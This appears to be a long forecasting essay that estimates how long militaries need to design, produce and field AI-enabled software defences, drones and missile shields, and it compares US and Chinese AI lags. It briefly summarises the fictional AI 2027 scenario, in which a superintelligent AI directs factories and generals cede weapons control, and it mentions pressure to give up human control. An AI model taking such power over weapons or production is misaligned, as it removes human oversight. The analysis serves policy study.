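User counts are evidence of delivery and basic training, but they are weak evidence of whether a force fights differently. The Pentagon's best published example of changed work comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where nine writers used GenAI.mil to produce a full set of orders for an exercise in six weeks. This was roughly four to six times faster than the six to nine months the task traditionally took a much larger staff. The example is the department's own account of one exercise, and it doesn't show whether the orders were better or worse.

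US Central Command used Claude in combat during Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System, as Kane and Chaudhry describe in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). That system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. A new model could reach commanders quickly because they already had the software, data links and procedures to use it.

The Department of War's strategy also gave each service chief and regional commander 30 days to name someone responsible for developing AI alongside new ways of fighting. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Naming those people should be quick, but finding out which new methods work could take years of exercises.

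#### Evidence from China

Generous and colleagues contrast American procurement problems with what they describe as tight integration between AI companies and the Chinese military, but they give no figures for how many Chinese units use AI or how well they use it. Contract records are firmer evidence. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the Chinese military awarded more than 2,800 AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024.

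The contracts show that China is buying AI on a large scale from many suppliers. They don't show how long delivery takes or whether commanders trust the results, and China publishes nothing comparable to the Pentagon's user counts. China also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so there is no recent combat record to check. This evidence gives a forecaster no good reason to assume that China absorbs AI much faster or much more slowly than the United States.

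### Whether the delay could disappear

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process" and less on the technology. He compared an unprepared military to someone who can't eat a feast because their jaw is wired shut. Another expert they interviewed thought that leaders had enough information about AI but didn't yet believe it at a gut level, and more briefings may not change that.

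#### War and fear of a rival

Militaries can learn which new weapons work by using them in war. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, told 80,000 Hours that militaries tend to be conservative because they can't know what works until they fight. He also argued that finding the best way to use a technology matters more than having it first. The war in Ukraine supports both points, since soldiers there adopted whatever kept working. But this learning starts only after the fighting does, so it would be little help to a country that faced a decisive attack on the first day, or to an attacker whose plan had to work the first time.

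Fear of a rival can bring weapons into service earlier. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the US Navy brought its target date for Polaris forward by several years. Replicator was a response to China's larger numbers of ships and missiles, but it had far less money and authority than Polaris. Fear seems to speed up delivery only when leaders also change budgets and rules.

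Scharre describes another form of pressure, in which a rival hands decisions to machines that are worse than people but faster. Other militaries might then give up human control sooner than they wanted to. They would absorb new weapons faster, possibly before anyone had established that the machines were safe to use.

#### AI planners and trainers

AI could also help forces absorb new weapons by writing manuals, running war games and teaching operators one to one. Suppose a force has to train 10,000 drone operators, and its schools can take 500 at a time on a ten-week course, five times a year. Training everyone would take four years. If AI tutors cut the course to five weeks, it would take two years, and if operators could learn on simulators at their own bases, it could take a few months. Units would still need live exercises to learn to work together, and those need space, equipment and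 time away from other duties.

Weapons that operate themselves would need fewer trained operators. The remaining work would shift to maintenance and command, which includes deciding when to use the weapons and how far to trust them. Even expensive equipment can fail without good user testing. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) cites the Army's augmented-reality headset as a costly programme that didn't give troops a usable capability. Soldiers who tried an early version reported headaches and nausea.

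Danzig's argument is stronger for weapons that change how a force is organised, as carriers did, than for a better model on an existing platform or a kit like the laser-guided bomb. AI trainers could help militaries absorb both kinds of weapon faster, but no military has yet shown that they can replace years of exercises.

#### Flexible factories and short-lived weapons

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, is more concerned about delivery. He argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that once intelligence is abundant, laboratories, test ranges, factories and field data will be the scarce inputs. He wants the Pentagon to pay for factories that can switch quickly between designs, and to keep them busy with steady orders for cheap, short-lived weapons. Money could move from maintaining old equipment to making new equipment.

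Shorter service lives let a military adopt new weapon designs faster. Suppose a country keeps 10,000 drones. If each lasts ten years, factories replace 1,000 a year, so a new design makes up 10% of the force after a year. If each lasts two years, factories replace 5,000 a year, and the new design makes up half the force after a year. The country also has five times the production capacity ready for a war. To afford this, it would need much cheaper drones or large savings on maintenance.

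Lavelle's proposal is persuasive for drones and missiles. It is less helpful for submarines, which take many years to build and are too expensive to replace often. The Department of War's call for modular designs may be more useful there, because a navy could change a sensor or computer without replacing the vessel. But frequent changes would give units more to learn, unless the designers kept the controls and spare parts the same.

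He also wants satellite links that send data from every flight and patrol to AI designers within seconds, so they can improve the next version. Jamming in Ukraine suggests forces shouldn't count on those links in wartime. Delayed data would still be useful, but each design cycle would take longer.

### Ranges for three kinds of change

These ranges are judgements based on the cases above. The shorter times apply to a war or a crash programme, and the longer ones to ordinary peacetime buying.

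| Change | First units can use it | Wide and effective use | Main cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | Days to 7 months | Months to 2 years | Drone software in Ukraine; ChatGPT on GenAI.mil |
| Modified drone | Weeks to 2 years | 1 to 4 years | Fibre-optic drones; Replicator |
| New platform | 4 to 12 years | 10 to 20 years | Polaris; recent US programmes; aircraft carriers |

How soon a military can field new software depends mostly on whether it already has an approved system to run it on. An update to such a system could meet the Pentagon's 30-day target, while a new supplier may need six months or more. The two-year limit for wide use is a guess, because GenAI.mil has existed for only a year.

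The four-year upper limit for drones assumes that Replicator's successor takes its full two years to reach thousands of drones. A country already making a similar drone in large numbers could be much faster.

The platform timelines start before the design is finished, so a forecaster should subtract any development already counted in the design interval. The F-15EX suggests that a proven design can reach full-rate production in under five years through peacetime procurement, though it built on an existing aircraft and production line. Pimpale's estimate of three to five years for missile defence is close to the pace of Atlas and Polaris, so it already assumes that AI or a crash programme removes most of the usual delay.

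## Combining the intervals into one estimate

Adding up the intervals usually makes the middle of the estimate too short and its range too wide. The three cases below use values from the ranges already given. All the totals are illustrative, and anyone with better information about one step can change that number and recalculate.

The clock starts when a leading developer has an automated coder. It stops at a different point in each case:

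- **Software defence:** most systems that run a widely used open-source program have installed fixes for a batch of serious flaws.
- **Modified drone:** trained units have thousands of a new version of an existing drone.
- **Missile-defence layer:** crews can operate enough ground-based interceptors and sensors to stop what a major power could still launch after a first strike.

| Months (low / middle / high) | Software defence | Modified drone | Missile-defence layer |
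|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder to superintelligence | 6 / 24 / 120 | 6 / 24 / 120 | 6 / 24 / 120 |
| Design and testing | 0.25 / 1 / 6 | 0.5 / 3 / 12 | 12 / 36 / 60 |
| Production or release | 0.5 / 6 / 24 | 6 / 12 / 24 | 12 / 36 / 72 |
| Installation, or training and fielding | 0.25 / 1.5 / 12 | 6 / 9 / 24 | 12 / 24 / 48 |
| **Sum after superintelligence** | 1 / 8.5 / 42 | 12.5 / 24 / 60 | 36 / 96 / 180 |
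| **Sum from the automated coder** | 7 / 32.5 / 162 | 18.5 / 48 / 180 | 42 / 120 / 300 |

The lead time uses Lifland's median of two years and his one-in-five chance of ten years or more. The six-month release time for software reflects the slow pace of volunteer maintainers. The drone's last two intervals total one to four years, the range for wide use of a modified drone. The low total for missile defence is Pimpale's three years, which already assumes a lot of help from AI.

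To turn these values into a range, suppose that each interval independently has a 25% chance of its low value, a 50% chance of its middle value and a 25% chance of its high value. Weighting all 81 combinations by their probability gives these totals:

| Illustrative total from the automated coder | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Software defence | 3.1 years | 1.2 to 11 years |
| Modified drone | 4.5 years | 2.5 to 13 years |
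| Missile-defence layer | 11 years | 7 to 19 years |

The lead time to superintelligence belongs in the total only if the design needs superintelligence. Project Glasswing already uses today's AI to find software flaws, and engineers already modify drones without superintelligence. For a modest weapon or defence, a planner should start counting at the design stage.

### Common errors in combining the stages

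Adding the medians of skewed intervals doesn't give the median of their total, as Lifland's median dates for the lead time showed. The middle values for software defence add up to 8.5 months after superintelligence, but the median of the combined distribution is about 12.5 months. The values for missile defence are more balanced, and both methods give 96 months.

Adding all the low values or all the high ones makes the opposite mistake. All four intervals would have to come out low, which has a 1-in-256 chance under these assumptions. The chance is higher if something affects every stage at once. A war, for example, might remove delays in testing, production and training.

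The sums are also based on each stage starting only after the previous one finishes. If a government starts building the interceptor plant 18 months before the design is complete, and trains crews during the last year of production, the middle total after superintelligence falls from 96 months to 66. That is five and a half years, close to the five and a quarter that Atlas took. The risk is that a late design change could force the government to re-equip the plant. It could also start building before superintelligence arrives, and the earlier it started, the less work would remain afterwards.

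Another error is to divide the total time by the speed-up in AI research. If, for example, only 36 of the 96 months for missile defence are design and paperwork, making that part ten times faster still leaves about 64 months.

A successful prototype can also make a project look closer to completion than it is. In the middle case for missile defence, the tested design is ready 60 months after the automated coder, but a working shield takes 120 months.

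### What happens after superintelligence in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how the later intervals might go with almost no delays. In the version where the race continues, a fictional AI called Agent-5 is "wildly superintelligent" by mid-2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive most rules. Agent-5 directs construction workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month.

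In 2029, both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, new missile interceptors, and new missiles that are harder to intercept. These weapons arrive about six to 18 months after mid-2028. That is plausible for modified drones under very good conditions, but shorter than even the low value for missile defence. Insect-sized drones are a new platform, so they would probably take longer than modified drones.

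The most important step is converting existing factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that this goes about five times faster than in the Second World War. They call this a reasonable guess but stress that they are very uncertain. At the wartime pace, conversion would take five years instead of one, and the weapons would arrive in about 2033.

A fivefold speedup would be close to what car makers already achieve when they re-equip a plant. Ford needed about three years to reach full output at Willow Run, and a fifth of that is about seven months. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) finds that car makers can already re-equip a US assembly plant in six to ten months. But those plants still make cars afterwards, whereas robot makers would have to convert many plants at once to products that nobody has made on that scale, and their suppliers would have to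 grow just as fast.

The supply of parts is a stronger objection to how fast the scenario builds robots. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current output of reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think 5–10 million humanoids a year would be plausible within three years of a huge jump in demand. The scenario reaches 12 million robots a year much sooner.

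The two figures aren't fully comparable. The scenario counts vehicles and factory machines as well as humanoids, while Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers. A superintelligence might design robots that need fewer reducers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) also suggests that AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. It would do this by making workers about twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by moving office workers into manual jobs. But Forethought still expects that producing millions of humanoids would take years after someone develops a perfect one.

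The scenario also depends on governments moving quickly. Its generals accept AI control of weapons because they fear China, and its regulators hardly slow the factories. A forecaster should take the scenario's timing more seriously if a car maker converts a plant to robot production within a few months and its suppliers keep up, but should lengthen the production interval if the plant stands idle for lack of parts.

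### How AI 2040: Plan A changes the order

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend delaying superintelligence by ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the United States and China could do this without trusting each other:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace the existing chips through sales records and power use, and expect to find 98.5% of them.
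3. They move those chips to data centres that both sides can inspect.
4. They raise the permitted level of AI capability together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.
5. They use those AIs to work on making superintelligence safe, and start an intelligence explosion in about 2040.

The lead time in this plan depends mainly on policy. Rodriguez and Cox say the economy would still roughly double every year, with AI-driven growth confined to zones that all parties monitor. If that lasted from 2035 to 2040, the economy would be 32 times its 2035 size when superintelligence arrived. Many of the factories and robots that are built after superintelligence in *AI 2027* would already exist, so a superintelligence's designs could reach production much sooner. A planner who adds a ten-year delay to the lead time should therefore shorten the production interval too.

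The plan depends on neither country hiding enough chips to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme using the missing 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain one. If research speed is proportional to compute, a rule of thumb in *AI 2027*, ten years of work on 1.5% of the chips equals about 55 days on all of them. If the hidden share were 5%, ten years would equal six months, which might be enough for a large part of an intelligence explosion.

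Better chips and algorithms would weaken the deal over time, because AI that now needs a giant data centre might eventually run on equipment small enough to hide. Astral Codex Ten also cites New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, as a reason to expect any deal to fail eventually. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists the collapse of the initial treaty and unexpectedly difficult verification among the ways the plan could fail.

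The political objection may be the hardest to answer. A commenter on the plan's announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI policy with China as the plan requires, and thought a worried government would be more likely to take over the AI companies. The plan assumes wise American leaders, so it is not evidence that a deal is likely. But if both countries began inspecting each other's data centres, a forecaster would have good reason to add years to the lead time. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology will take one to two years to develop.

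### Comparing the total with a rival's lag

The same intervals can be used to estimate how long a country that leads in AI would be the only one with a new weapon. This also requires an estimate of how far behind its rival is, and the best data on that gap come from open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Epoch AI compared the best open model with the best closed ones for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. The open models were also 8 points behind on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI separately estimates that the leading models gain 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

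These gaps may be underestimates, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release all their best models. They also compare kinds of model, not countries. When Epoch AI compared countries, it found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models in jumps, so the gap depends on which models an analyst matches. The writer prefers to fit a smooth trend to each side and compare the trends. That gives a steadier estimate, but it could miss a sudden acceleration.

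The leader's advantage can also grow while its lead in months stays constant. With Chan and colleagues' central values, the efficiency of the leader's software doubles nine times in about 17 months. A rival following the same path four months behind would have completed only about four and a half doublings by then, leaving the leader's software more than 20 times as efficient. At the start, the same four-month lead would amount to less than one doubling.

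#### Who gets the drone first

The table uses the middle values for the modified drone, which the leader fields 24 months after it reaches superintelligence.

| Rival | When the rival fields the drone | Leader's time alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months behind, equal industry | Month 28 | 4 months |
| 14 months behind, equal industry | Month 38 | 14 months |
| 4 months behind, takes 24 months to produce it | Month 40 | 16 months |
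| Steals the finished design in month 3 | Month 24 | None |
| 4 months behind, takes 6 months to produce it | Month 22 | None, the rival is 2 months ahead |

If the leader and its rival have equal industrial capacity, the leader is the only one with the drone for exactly as long as its lead in AI, however long production takes. But if that lead is four months, the rival has equally good design tools for the last 20 of the 24 months before the leader's drone is ready, and could use that time to work on a counter.

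For missile defence, even the low value of 36 months is more than twice the largest gap Epoch AI measured between the two countries. The leader would therefore be the only one with a shield only if the gap grew a lot during the intelligence explosion or the rival built more slowly.

#### Copying, theft and factories

A rival can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation explains little of the strength of Kimi K3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, blocking distillation would not protect the American lead for long.

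In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important benchmarks, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports. Both can be true, because a model can do well on general benchmarks and still be behind at hacking.

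A rival country with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers, even if it matches the leader's models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A rival could therefore be four months behind today and still take years to reach superintelligence.

For the same reason, stealing a model might close the gap only briefly. Stealing finished weapon designs could be more useful, because the thief could go straight to production. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to also consider sabotaging the leader's AI project, which would make the project take longer.

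Industrial capacity could outweigh all of this. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. If both sides need a new plant, China could finish at least 15 months sooner, which is twice its average lag in AI. Western countries could avoid much of that delay by converting existing plants.

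A difference in growth rates would also compound over time. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, one economy grows by 150% a year and the other by 100%. If they start at the same size, the first is about nine times as large as the second after ten years.

#### When attackers get the same tools

For software defence, the important rival is an attacker waiting for equally good AI. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months.

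In the middle case, software defences would protect most users 8.5 months after the AI is ready, about two months after attackers got similar tools. Cutting the release step from six months to less than four would protect most users before attackers had those tools.

Turning a published fix into an attack is already cheap. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

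### Which inputs and events should change the estimate

Changing the lead time from its low value to its high value adds 114 months to every total, more than the same change to any other interval. If a forecaster could rule out the ten-year value and keep the relative weights of the other two, the upper end of the drone's range would fall from 13 years to five and a half. Evidence that software progress keeps accelerating without more chips or staff would support ruling out the ten-year value.

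For someone who already knows when superintelligence will arrive, the later intervals matter more:

| Case | Interval that matters most | Change from low to high | Event that should shorten the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software defence | Release by maintainers | 23.5 months | Maintainers patch most serious flaws within two months of a report |
| Modified drone | Production and training equally | 18 months each | A peacetime force fields thousands of a new version, with trained crews, within a year |
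| Missile-defence layer | Production | 60 months | A new interceptor plant reaches full output within a year of the start of construction |

Failures should lengthen the estimate in the same way. If the new interceptors can't tell warheads from unfamiliar decoys, for instance, the design interval for that part starts again, even if the factory is ready.
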